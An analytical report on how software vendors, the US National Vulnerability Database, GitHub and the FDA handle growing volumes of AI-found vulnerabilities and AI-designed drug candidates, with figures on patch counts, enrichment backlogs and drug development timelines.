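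Microsoft credits AI for the increase but has not attributed every flaw to its own scanner. It also has not said what share of the fixes AI drafted or how many people review them. Even at ten hours of review each, October's fixes would have taken 14,000 hours, a month's work for about 90 engineers, and a company of Microsoft's size can find that many. The count of fixes does not include confirmed flaws that are still waiting, so although capacity has grown, these figures do not show whether it has caught up.

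### The advantage of fixing one's own code

Anthropic drew the same contrast in May. Claude Security, a tool for business customers, scans a company's own code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the model Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By then, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to companies fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

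The explanation is plausible, but the two numbers are a poor test of it. Anthropic does not say how severe the 2,100 flaws were, how many companies fixed them or how many findings those companies left alone. Company code that few outsiders have examined probably contains more easy flaws than well-known open-source projects do. Anthropic also sells Claude Security, and its count does not show how carefully customers reviewed the patches or how many of the patches worked.

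Other companies have had similar results. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, used Mythos to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and its team judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Google reportedly fixed a record 429 flaws in its Chrome browser in June.

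All these companies could change both sides of the load formula. They found more hours because managers could move paid staff off other work, which isn't possible with volunteers. They spent fewer hours on each finding because the person assigned to it already knew the code and the companies already had machines to build the program and run thousands of tests. They also save the time that outside reports require for correspondence, rating disputes and deadline negotiations.

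The companies could not have bought all of this quickly. Mozilla built its harness on fuzzing systems it already had, and Microsoft wants to reuse OSS-Fuzz's because MDASH sometimes runs out of time while building a program. A foundation that pays for more reviewers on a volunteer project would still have to give them time to learn the code and, in some cases, a test system to work with.

### What customers have to test

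Firefox normally updates itself, so larger releases create little work for most users. But users depend on Mozilla to deliver updates quickly, because the changed code is often public before the new version reaches them. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) shows that an AI model can exploit this gap. Mozilla has shortened the gap by releasing new versions more often since September.

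Many companies that run Windows test updates before installing them, in case a change disrupts other software they depend on. Security experts told Krebs on Security that Microsoft's record releases were straining the teams that do this. Windows itself received 1,102 of the fixes in October (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft just broke its October Patch Tuesday record again*) and 726 in November (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft's November 2026 security update fixes 726 vulnerabilities on Windows*).

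Testing an update with 1,102 fixes need not take eleven times as long as testing one with 100. Windows updates are cumulative, meaning that one package contains all the fixes for a given version, and a company can run the same trial of its important programs whatever the package contains. But the chance that something breaks does grow. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disrupting a given company, independently of the others:

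| Fixes in the update | Chance that at least one causes trouble |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 726 | 52% |
| 1,102 | 67% |

To keep the risk at 10% with 1,102 fixes, Microsoft would have to make each fix about eleven times less likely to cause trouble. When something breaks, the cause is also harder to find among a thousand changes. According to 何, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November that the large number of flaws found by AI could lead to more outages if the industry handled them badly.

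Microsoft lets some organizations test security updates before release through its validation program. If one change causes trouble, a company can often reverse it and keep the rest of the update. Microsoft also publishes optional previews two weeks before the monthly release, but these contain only new features and quality improvements, so customers cannot use them to test the security fixes, the part of the release that has grown. Companies that would rather not test each update themselves can let Microsoft's Autopatch service install updates automatically.

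In October Microsoft also began sorting the flaws in its software into "risk cohorts" to help customers organize their own analysis. It stresses that these groups do not replace an assessment of each flaw. Dustin Childs reviews the monthly releases for the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys vulnerability reports. In *The October 2026 Security Update Review* (2026), he welcomes the groups as a return to Microsoft's old security bulletins and admits that he has run out of ideas for presenting so many bugs.

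Few of these flaws are known to have been used in attacks. By mid-October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had added 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra advises customers to start with those. Chris Goettl of Ivanti, which sells software for managing updates, counts 217 additions to the catalog across all vendors by November, compared with about 95,000 new CVEs.

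For Windows itself, this advice saves less work than a reader might expect from the numbers. A company cannot install the fix for one exploited flaw without the thousand others in the same package, though it can choose which computers to update first. The catalog also lists only flaws that somebody has noticed being exploited, so a company that waits for an entry is relying on someone else to be attacked first and notice. Nor do faster Windows updates fix flaws in network-edge equipment and in tools for IT management or remote access, which Goettl says made up 44% of the year's exploited flaws.

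There is no good measurement yet of how the larger updates have affected installation times. Microsoft's monthly totals cover fixes, not installations, and the warnings about overworked teams don't include figures for delays. Customers may be taking longer to install the updates, or they may have responded by testing less.

Mozilla and Microsoft confirmed and repaired the flaws themselves, which left their customers better off. But Microsoft's customers still had a larger update to test. Microsoft checks a fix once for all its customers, while every company that tests the update repeats much of the same work with its own mix of software. The company's IT team also receives updates from other vendors, such as the 174 fixes Adobe released on the day of Microsoft's October record. Each vendor can add reviewers for its own product, but this doesn't give its customers more staff to test and install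 all the updates.

Anthropic advises organizations to test and deploy patches faster, and to rely more on measures that protect them even when a patch is late, such as a second login step and detailed logs. A company that shortens its tests without adding testers or better test systems spends less time exposed to known flaws, but runs a greater risk that an update will halt its operations.

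## The US National Vulnerability Database: choosing which flaws to analyze

An IT team with a thousand fixes to test needs to know which of its programs each flaw affects and how serious the flaw is. Many teams get this information from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a free public database run since 2005 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's analysts used to study every published flaw, but since April 2026 they have studied only those that meet one of three criteria.

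### What the analysts add

A new CVE record contains an identifier and a short description, and often a severity score from whoever submitted it. The NVD copies each record automatically, usually within an hour. Analysts then "enrich" it, in steps that NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process* sets out:

| Addition | What it gives the user |
|---|---|
| Labeled references | Links to advisories, patches and other public information, sorted by kind |
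| Type of flaw | A standard category, such as use-after-free |
| Severity score | A number from 0 to 10, based on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does |
| Affected products | A list of vulnerable versions in a format that software can read |

A second experienced team member checks the result before NIST publishes it.

Compiling the product list takes most of the time. The analyst has to work out which versions are vulnerable and name each one according to NIST's dictionary, which may not contain the product yet. A company's scanning software can then compare the list with the company's inventory and raise an alert if it finds a match. Without the list, a scanner that relies on the NVD may miss a vulnerable program.

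Scoring a flaw's severity takes less time but a lot of judgment. For the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), three security specialists scored a random sample of flaws, with two of them scoring each flaw separately. The two agreed on only 8 of 69 flaws. This was a strict test, since they had to match on every component of the score, and NIST replied that its own analysts train for months and double-check each other. Still, the result suggests that a severity score alone is an unreliable basis for deciding what to fix first.

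The analysts are contractors. In the month before 7 April 2026, NIST counted an average of about 300,000 visitors a day to the database.

### How the backlog formed

Analysts generally kept up until February 2024, when their contract lapsed and the work almost stopped. According to the Office of Inspector General, NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not bid again, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor. The cybersecurity agency CISA, which had paid about half of the database's costs in 2023, also ended its contribution. NIST signed a new contract in May 2024, but the new team was not fully trained until November.

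NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That required processing about 6,200 records a month, and it has never managed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Even the most urgent records were often late. During this period, CISA listed as exploited 226 flaws that NIST had not yet analyzed, and 34% of them waited more than one working day for analysis.

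NIST's lawyers objected that the inspectors should have mentioned the spread of AI and the growing number of flaws. The backlog began because the analysts had no contract and stopped work, not because of AI, but the growth in submissions helps explain why they never caught up. In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but the CVE program published 48,171, a load of about 1.15 new records for each one enriched.

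Some of the analysts' effort also went to waste because CISA had started its own enrichment program in May 2024. By the end of 2025, CISA and NIST had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, using the same contractor. CISA stopped listing affected products in December 2024, partly because the task took so long, which left NIST as the only government source of that information.

### The rules of April 2026

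NIST (2026) announced on 15 April that it would no longer try to enrich everything. Its analysts now give priority to three groups:

1. flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, which they aim to enrich within one business day
2. flaws in software that the federal government uses
3. flaws in critical software as a 2021 executive order defines it, such as programs that run with special privileges, have direct access to networks or control access to data

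Every other flaw gets an entry but is labeled as not scheduled for analysis. NIST moved its whole backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into this category. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter has supplied one, and it reanalyzes a changed record only if the change affects what its analysts added. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will provide as resources allow.

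NIST concedes that its criteria may miss some flaws with a large impact. It has not estimated what share of new CVEs will qualify.

NIST's Harold Booth said at VulnCon, a vulnerability management conference, that keeping up was impossible with current methods (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*, 2026). According to Jericho's *VDB Woes* (2026), one of the two biggest problems of any vulnerability database is the time needed for analysis, and therefore the size of the team. The other is that the work never ends and keeps growing.

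More money would have helped. The database cost roughly $7.6 million in 2023. If costs rose in proportion to the number of records, full coverage at 2026 volumes would cost perhaps $20 million to $30 million a year, which is very little for a service with so many users. But the last new team took six months to train, and in 2026 the number of flaws doubled faster than NIST could have hired staff.

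### More than 100,000 flaws

The forecasts for 2026 were all too low. The inspectors expected the total to pass 60,000, and Jerry Gamblin of the network equipment maker Cisco predicted 70,135. By 18 November the count had passed 100,000, or about 9,500 a month, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). Even if NIST's analysts had matched their best month every month, they would have covered only about half.

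As with Firefox, the count is a poor measure of danger. Some projects, like curl, have raised their threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, and some entries describe flaws that don't exist. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single GitHub repository and found that 54 were AI-generated fakes. The fakes still reached the NVD, and one of the 55 CVEs had the maximum severity score of 10.

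GitHub's figures show the same growth at an earlier stage. More than 1.7 million projects on the site let outsiders report vulnerabilities privately to the maintainers. GitHub also assigns CVE identifiers and keeps its own database of advisories, which its security alerts draw on. GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026) compares the start of the year with May:

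| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Private reports per week | about 550 | over 3,000 |
| Advisories from projects per week | about 650 | over 5,000 |

Maintainers requested almost 4,000 CVEs from GitHub in May, nearly ten times as many as a year before. GitHub granted 91 to 94% of requests throughout the surge and takes this as a sign that the quality of requests has held up. But the rate is weak evidence of the quality of private reports, because a maintainer has usually looked at a flaw before requesting a CVE. There were about 13,000 private reports in May, so most had not led to a request to GitHub by the end of the month.

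GitHub's curators check each advisory before marking it as reviewed. They published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May, more than five times the usual number, and still fell behind. Publication delays grew to about a week and then, for many advisories, to several weeks. A complete advisory takes a curator a few minutes, but a growing share are incomplete. For those, the curator may have to search old releases to find which versions are vulnerable, or work out which of several similarly named packages the reporter meant.

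In October, GitHub limited private vulnerability reporting. *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) interprets this as an admission that disclosure involving human maintainers doesn't scale. However, on 30 November, *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) described researchers as using the channel at record scale.

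### The case for choosing

Attackers use about 1.4% of these flaws, according to the data vendor VulnCheck, which finds that the share has stayed near that level. That would be about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws. If analysts could recognize those in advance, NIST's team could enrich all of them in two weeks at its 2025 pace.

One of the two main ways defenders look for exploited flaws is to check a known-exploited list such as CISA's catalog, whose entries federal civilian agencies must fix within two weeks. Such a list sorts flaws into only two groups, listed and unlisted, but it is very reliable about the flaws it includes.

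The best-known score for predicting exploitation is the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from FIRST, an international association of security teams. Its statistical model learns from past attacks which features tend to precede exploitation, such as the kind of software or the existence of public attack code. Every day it estimates the probability that someone will observe an attempt to exploit each flaw in the next 30 days. Under EPSS, a flaw with a severity of 7 and a 40% chance of exploitation ranks above one with a severity of 10 and a 0.1% chance.

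Researchers keep proposing new ways to rank flaws. Leiden University's *Measuring Github popularity as new tool in the box against cyber attacks* (2026) presents a metric that uses GitHub popularity to identify the flaws that deserve attention first. Abdullahi advises security teams to combine evidence of exploitation with two factors that NIST cannot judge for them: how exposed their own systems are and how much the business depends on those systems.

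### What the 1.4% leaves out

If attackers use a steady 1.4% of published flaws, they would have used about 670 of those from 2025 and would use at least twice as many of those from 2026. Analyzing only selected flaws saves a great deal of work, but the number needing urgent analysis would still at least double.

Like CISA's catalog, the figure misses attacks that nobody noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit recent flaws. The catalog's 217 additions by November, some of them older flaws, are far fewer than 1,400. Much of that gap must come from differences in what each organization accepts as evidence and how widely it looks. VulnCheck sells data on exploitation, so it benefits when customers think they need help choosing among flaws. That interest would not obviously lead it to understate the share of flaws that are exploited, because a longer list of exploited flaws is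 a better product.

Some flaws also stay out of the 1.4% because people fixed them in time. They needed attention, and they got it.

Analysts have to choose before they know which flaws attackers will use, and mistakes add up when the total is large. Suppose a predictor recognizes 80% of the flaws that attackers will exploit and wrongly flags 5% of the others. These accuracy figures are invented for illustration, but they show what happens to 100,000 flaws if AI makes attacks cheaper and the exploited share triples:

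| Exploited share | Flaws flagged for review | Exploited flaws missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 6,050 | 280 |
| 4.2% | 8,150 | 840 |

The reviewers' workload grows by about a third, while the number of dangerous flaws they never see triples. In practice, the predictor would probably also get worse, because it was trained on data from a time when writing an exploit took a skilled person days or weeks.

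The share may not rise. Attackers can run the same models as defenders, but Valsorda, who used to lead the Go programming language's security team, thinks they probably have the same difficulty telling real flaws from false ones (*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, 2026). This is only partly reassuring, because a maintainer has to deal with every serious flaw without breaking anything, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works and can often find out by trying it.

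NIST's criteria are less exposed to this problem than a pure prediction score would be, because only the first depends on known attacks. The other two depend on who uses the software and what it does, which analysts can know on the day a flaw appears. These two criteria can leave out software used mainly by others, such as a program for schools or small shops that doesn't count as critical. If attackers exploit a flaw in such a program, NIST will enrich the record once CISA lists the flaw, which happens after attacks have begun.

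The stronger objection is that choosing requires information, and enrichment supplied much of it. A company can safely ignore a flaw in a product it doesn't own, but first it has to learn which products the flaw affects. When NIST leaves the product list out of a record, every user has to work it out separately or pay someone who has. VulnCheck offered its own data within days of NIST's announcement (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck's Commitment to Expanding Access to Vulnerability Enrichment*). Gold Eagle, the US government's planned clearinghouse, might also help organizations set priorities, although experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had promised too much.

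### AI tools and the final decision

NIST hopes that AI will let it cover more records. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes a tool called V-etalon, which the agency is developing to help with enrichment, and NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) promised early results from using an AI agent workflow at the database. NIST is also looking into automatic severity scores. The inspectors tried an AI model on their own scoring test and found it about as inconsistent as the people, so automation may reduce the work of scoring without making the scores more reliable.

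NIST has not said whether a person approves what the new tools produce. Its published process, last updated in April, still ends with a check by an experienced team member. In August, NIST asked the public 30 questions about modernizing the database, including how to use AI, with answers due by 13 October. GitHub, by contrast, says its AI tools help with research, such as finding the right package, and curators still make every decision. It argues that skipping verification would spread false alerts to everyone who relies on its data.

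GCVE (2026), another project for tracking vulnerabilities, responded to NIST's change by proposing automatic enrichment. There is a good case for trying this on the records that NIST no longer schedules, because they often get no analysis otherwise. In *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), Tyler Reguly of Fortra said he would not yet trust AI to repair critical systems. A wrong database entry is easier to undo than a bad repair, if users can see which entries no person has checked. But companies' scanners read the entries automatically, so if an enrichment tool leaves out an affected version, people running that version may get no warning.

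## Drug regulators: reviewing medicines designed with AI

NIST cut its workload by leaving most flaws unanalyzed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't do the same with new medicines, because outside declared emergencies a company may not sell one until the agency approves it. Some companies now use AI to design drug candidates in little more than a year. The most advanced of these candidates have spent far more time in human trials than they will spend in review, so more reviewers or faster review tools would not bring them to patients much sooner.

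### From a candidate to a medicine

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects.

AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* collects the FDA's general figures for the three phases of human trials:

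| Phase | Main question | People | Usual length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares gives six or seven successes for every hundred drugs that enter Phase 1. Most candidates therefore fail in trials, before anyone applies to sell them.

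The company then submits a full application. The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether it is complete enough to review. After that, the agency aims to finish 90% of standard reviews of new drugs within ten months and 90% of priority reviews within six, or about twelve and eight months from submission. Priority review is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments.

Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists divide up the application. They rerun the company's analyses on individual patients' data, and inspectors visit factories and some of the hospitals that ran the trials. Much of the work requires judgment. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, cleared or almost cleared the skin of about 70% of patients in its main trials, against 11 to 13% on placebo. But AJMC (2026) reports serious adverse events in 3% of patients on the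 drug, compared with less than 1% on placebo and 1.5% on apremilast, an older pill. Reviewers have to work out whether the drug caused the difference. They might find a harmless explanation, such as patients on the drug being observed for longer, or a risk that belongs on the label.

Under a 1938 US law, a company could start selling a new medicine if the FDA did not object within a set period, initially 60 days. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept the sedative thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking for better safety data. In other countries, the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring the FDA to explicitly approve each new drug, based on substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works.

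FDA officials now have to defend their decision whether they approve a drug or refuse it. A company can contest a refusal at a hearing and in court. After approving a new drug, the FDA must publish its reviews, including disagreements within the team and the names of the officials who took part and agreed to be named. Patients cannot test a medicine themselves, and the company has money at stake, so someone without a financial interest has to answer for the decision.

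The old default still applies to the first human trials, which may begin if the regulator does not object within 30 days. If AI tools multiplied the number of candidate drugs, reviewers would probably be overloaded here first. They would have to let some trials begin after a hasty check or object just to gain time.

### Which AI-designed drug is furthest along

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, if it counts as such a drug. The FDA has given it a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports.

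The biotechnology company Nimbus combined physics-based simulations with machine learning to discover zasocitinib, assessing more than 13,000 compounds. The drug's target, the protein TYK2, was already known. Peter Tummino, Nimbus's head of research, has said that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use" for zasocitinib.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the label. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Hong Kong-listed Insilico Medicine used one AI system to pick the target, a protein called TNIK, and another to design the molecule. In September, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in what it called the world's first Phase III trial of a drug driven by generative AI. Whether it was the first also depends on definitions, because Generate Biomedicines reportedly gave the first Phase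 III patient a dose of GB-0895, an asthma antibody it calls "optimized using AI", in January. But asthma researchers already knew that antibody's target, so rentosertib remains the most advanced drug for which AI supplied both the target and the molecule.

The drug's development dates are unusually well documented. Insilico Medicine's *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* reports that the company chose the target in 2019 and the final candidate 18 months later, in February 2021. Tests in people began in late 2021. The first full safety trial had 78 healthy participants, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's paper on the discovery.

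The next trial, Phase IIa, ran from April 2023 to August 2024 with 71 patients in China. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 milliliters over 12 weeks in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20.3 in those on placebo. Each average comes from about 18 people, because the trial had four groups. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* lists liver toxicity, diarrhea and low potassium among the rare side effects.

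The Phase III trial will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks. Respiratory Therapy reports that 47 centers in China will take part and that the main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity. The trial registry lists October 2029 as the estimated date for the main results.

### Where the years go

These dates show how much time a faster design or a faster review could save. For rentosertib, the calculation below counts from August 2019 and assumes that Insilico applies to the FDA as soon as it has the Phase III results and gets a standard twelve-month review. This is optimistic, because the FDA may want more evidence from American patients, as it did in 2022 when it turned down sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial took place only in China. A US Phase IIa trial of rentosertib was planned for only 60 patients.

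*Takeda Acquires Nimbus' Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (LifeSciVC, 2022), written by one of Nimbus's founders, dates the start of work on zasocitinib to the fall of 2011 and Nimbus's request to begin human trials to November 2019. Takeda had its main Phase 3 results by December 2025, when AJMC (2025) reported that the company planned to apply for approval in the next fiscal year. A decision under priority review in mid-March 2027 implies an application around July 2026.

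| Stage | Rentosertib, months | Saved by halving | Zasocitinib, months | Saved by halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design and laboratory tests | 28 | 14 | 97 | 48.5 |
| Human trials and the gaps between them | 94 | 47 | 73 | 36.5 |
| Preparing the application | not counted | – | 7 | 3.5 |
| Review | 12 (assumed) | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 134 | | 185 | |

Review accounts for 9% of rentosertib's timeline and 4% of zasocitinib's. Even if the FDA reviewed applications instantly, rentosertib would still need more than ten years.

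Faster design saves a lot of time when design is slow. Nimbus spent years on one part of the TYK2 protein before switching to another that let the drug avoid related proteins. Halving that stage would have saved about four years. Insilico Medicine (2026) says it now reaches a candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual two and a half to four years. The company has chosen 31 candidates this way and has permission to test 13 of them in humans. But rentosertib's design took only 18 months, so halving it again would save nine months out of eleven years.

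The trials are slow largely because patients are hard to find. Each Phase IIa patient took the drug for 12 weeks, but the trial lasted 16 months. That left about a year to recruit 71 people at about 22 hospitals, or roughly one patient per hospital every four months. The Phase III schedule leaves about two years beyond the 52 weeks of treatment, which implies a similar pace across 47 centers. Another 25 months, about twice the length of a standard review, passed between the last Phase IIa visit and the first Phase III patient. In that time the company analyzed and published its results, consulted regulators and prepared the larger trial.

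The FDA still has some influence over this stage because it decides how much evidence is enough. If regulators had lowered the standard of proof and accepted the 12-week results, rentosertib could have reached patients years earlier. Hiring more reviewers would not save that time.

Past trials in this disease are a reason not to do so. Pamrevlumab, another drug for pulmonary fibrosis, slowed the loss of lung capacity in a Phase 2 trial of 103 patients that lasted almost a year, then failed in Phase 3 in 2023. But half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, so many people diagnosed when rentosertib's Phase 3 trial began will die before its results arrive.

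AI may help to shorten the trials. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, endorsed a statistical method from the company Unlearn. A model trained on earlier patients predicts how each new participant would do without the drug. Statisticians then remove the predicted part of the variation between participants, which makes a real effect easier to see:

patients needed = original number × (1 − r²)

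Here r is the correlation between predicted and actual outcomes, from 0 for useless predictions to 1 for perfect ones. If r is 0.5, a trial that would otherwise need 320 patients would need only 240. If recruiting 320 takes two years, the smaller trial would save six months, as much as halving the FDA's review would. But with 80 fewer participants, rare side effects would be harder to notice.

Better candidates would help too, but mainly if they succeed in the later phases. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but that the advantage may not last. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but it never got past an early trial. If 85% of AI drugs passed Phase 1 instead of 70%, and success rates in the later phases stayed the same, a hundred candidates would yield seven or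 eight successes instead of six or seven.

Testing more candidates would also require more volunteers, and using AI to propose more molecules for a disease does not increase the number of patients who could test them. If a typical Phase 2 trial has 70 to 300 patients, testing a hundred candidates takes between 14,000 and 100,000 people, most of them in Phase 3.

The US health department has a plan, Operation Trialblazer, to speed up drug research, partly because the country is losing clinical trials to China. In *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, Bilodeau (2026) doubts that the plan will be enough.

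### Reviewers, fees and staff cuts

Unlike curl and NIST, the FDA charges for its reviews. Drug companies have paid fees to fund them since 1992, and in return the agency has committed to target review times. In fiscal year 2026, the fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.7 million, so more applications bring in more money for reviewers.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for standard new drugs had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. A somewhat higher share of the drugs approved under the new system had later left the market for safety reasons, though the size of the increase depended on which years the auditors compared. The fees shortened approval times as intended, but these findings don't rule out some loss of safety from faster review.

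AI-designed drugs have not yet added much to the final reviews. The FDA's drug center approved 55 new drugs in 2023 and 50 in 2024, none of them designed with AI. The agency should have warning of any surge, because a drug spends years in trials before the company applies for approval. The main trial results for GB-0895 are due around the end of 2028, and those for rentosertib almost a year later. curl's maintainers had no such warning before the reports they received jumped to ten a day.

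A warning helps only if the FDA can hire, and it has recently lost staff. In spring 2025 the US health department cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said drug reviewers were exempt, but many other employees left by choice, and reviewers lost colleagues who had supported their work. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still recovering in November 2026 and that the staff shortage was affecting drug companies.

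The FDA missed some review deadlines. In June 2025, KalVista announced that a heavy workload and limited resources would cause the agency to miss the target date for the company's drug against hereditary angioedema, which causes sudden and sometimes dangerous swelling. The agency approved it in early July. A delay of a few weeks is hard on patients who need the drug, but it is short compared with the years of trials. Staff shortages may do more damage earlier, when companies need the agency's advice on trial design, because a flawed design can delay a drug by years even if the agency meets every review deadline.

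The FDA also tried to make some reviews much faster. In June 2025 its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, announced national priority vouchers, which promised selected companies a decision within one or two months of submitting a complete application. Reviewers would study much of the material in advance, and senior staff would meet for a day to discuss the drug, as hospital doctors do with difficult cancer cases.

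Critics doubted that the agency had the legal authority to issue the vouchers, objected to the large role of political appointees in choosing the drugs, and feared that reviewers would miss safety problems. The vouchers also did not increase review capacity. When a reviewer drops other work for a priority drug, the other applicants wait longer, much as an inflated severity rating delays other reports at a software project. For rentosertib, a two-month review would save ten months out of 134.

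Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA had quietly shelved the program by November 2026. The agency also seems to have stopped publishing the letters in which it tells companies why it has not approved their drugs, a practice it had expanded in 2025. Without those letters, outsiders have a harder time judging whether it refuses drugs for good reasons. The FDA also has no permanent head. Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time in December, and some analysts expect no permanent commissioner before President Trump's term ends, according to Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*.

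### The FDA's own AI tools

The FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant built on a large language model, for all its staff in June 2025. Employees can use it to summarize reports of side effects, compare drug labels, write code for databases and choose which factories to inspect first. The agency said that Elsa runs in a secure government cloud and that the model was not trained on companies' confidential applications.

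The best-known figure for time saved comes from an FDA scientist in a pilot of the technology, who said it cut some of his review tasks from three days to minutes. This is one person's account of part of the work, and a review also involves long exchanges with the company. In December 2025 the FDA reported that more than 70% of its staff had used Elsa, but that figure doesn't measure how much time the tool saves.

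CNN reported in July 2025 that employees had seen Elsa cite studies that do not exist and misrepresent real ones. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could make things up, as other language models do, and Makary stressed that nobody had to use it. Fluent false reports created a similar problem for curl. A reviewer has to look up every study that Elsa cites, which reduces the time saved by the summary. Errors matter less when the reviewer can check the output at a glance, such as when Elsa reorganizes a table that is open on the same screen.

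Since December 2025, the FDA has also offered its staff AI agents for longer tasks, such as managing meetings, checking reviews and monitoring drugs already on sale. The agents are optional too, and people still make the decisions. The agency could find out what the tools contribute by timing comparable parts of reviews with and without them, including the time reviewers spend correcting mistakes.

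Even very good tools would shorten rentosertib's eleven-year timeline by only a few months. They could help more with the 30-day check before the first trial, or when an understaffed team is about to miss its deadlines.

### What regulators ask about AI

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI that companies use to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover drug discovery, so reviewers don't have to retrace how Insilico used its software to design rentosertib. They can judge the drug by its effects in laboratory tests and in patients. The agency had received more than 500 submissions with some AI component by the time it issued the guidance.

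When AI does supply evidence, the draft asks the company to go through seven steps:

1. State the question that the model helps to answer.
2. Define what the model does and how much else informs the answer.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on the model's influence and on the harm a wrong decision could do.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible enough for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
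6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough.

In one of the FDA's examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and a model predicts which trial participants are unlikely to suffer it. Those participants go home after a dose, while the others stay under observation for a day. If the model alone decides who goes home and is wrong, a patient may have the reaction away from medical care, so the risk is high and the company has to supply strong evidence for the model. The company would need much less evidence if everyone stayed in the hospital.

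In Europe, the EMA adopted a paper on AI in September 2024 that takes a similar approach. The agency considers the risk from AI in drug discovery low, since a poor model mostly wastes the company's own money, but it expects more care if the results later support an application. For the trials that decide approval, a company must freeze its model before anyone sees the trial's outcomes. Otherwise the company could adjust the model, even unintentionally, until the drug looked effective. In January 2026 the EMA and the FDA published ten shared principles for good use of AI in drug development.

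These documents set out what companies should prepare, which can reduce the rounds of questions. They also give reviewers something new to check. A team that used to need a physician and a statistician may now also need someone who can tell whether a model's test data resemble the patients in the trial, and the FDA competes with technology companies for people with that skill.

### Medicines in an emergency

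When the US health secretary declares an emergency, the FDA can authorize a drug it has not approved. The condition must be serious or life-threatening, with no adequate approved alternative to the drug. The agency needs only reason to believe that the drug may work and that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, rather than substantial evidence that it works. The FDA can revise or revoke the authorization at any time.

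AI contributed to one such case. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI, whose software searches medical literature for links between drugs and diseases, suggested the arthritis pill baricitinib for Covid-19. A trial with about 1,000 hospital patients began in May, and the FDA authorized the drug in combination with another in November. This took nine months, against more than ten years for rentosertib. Most of the difference came from the drug and the disease rather than from AI. Baricitinib had been on sale for arthritis since 2018, so doctors knew a lot about its safety. Covid patients were filling hospitals, so recruiting was quick, and researchers could see within weeks whether a patient recovered. Faster FDA review would not give a new molecule for a slowly progressing disease any of these advantages.

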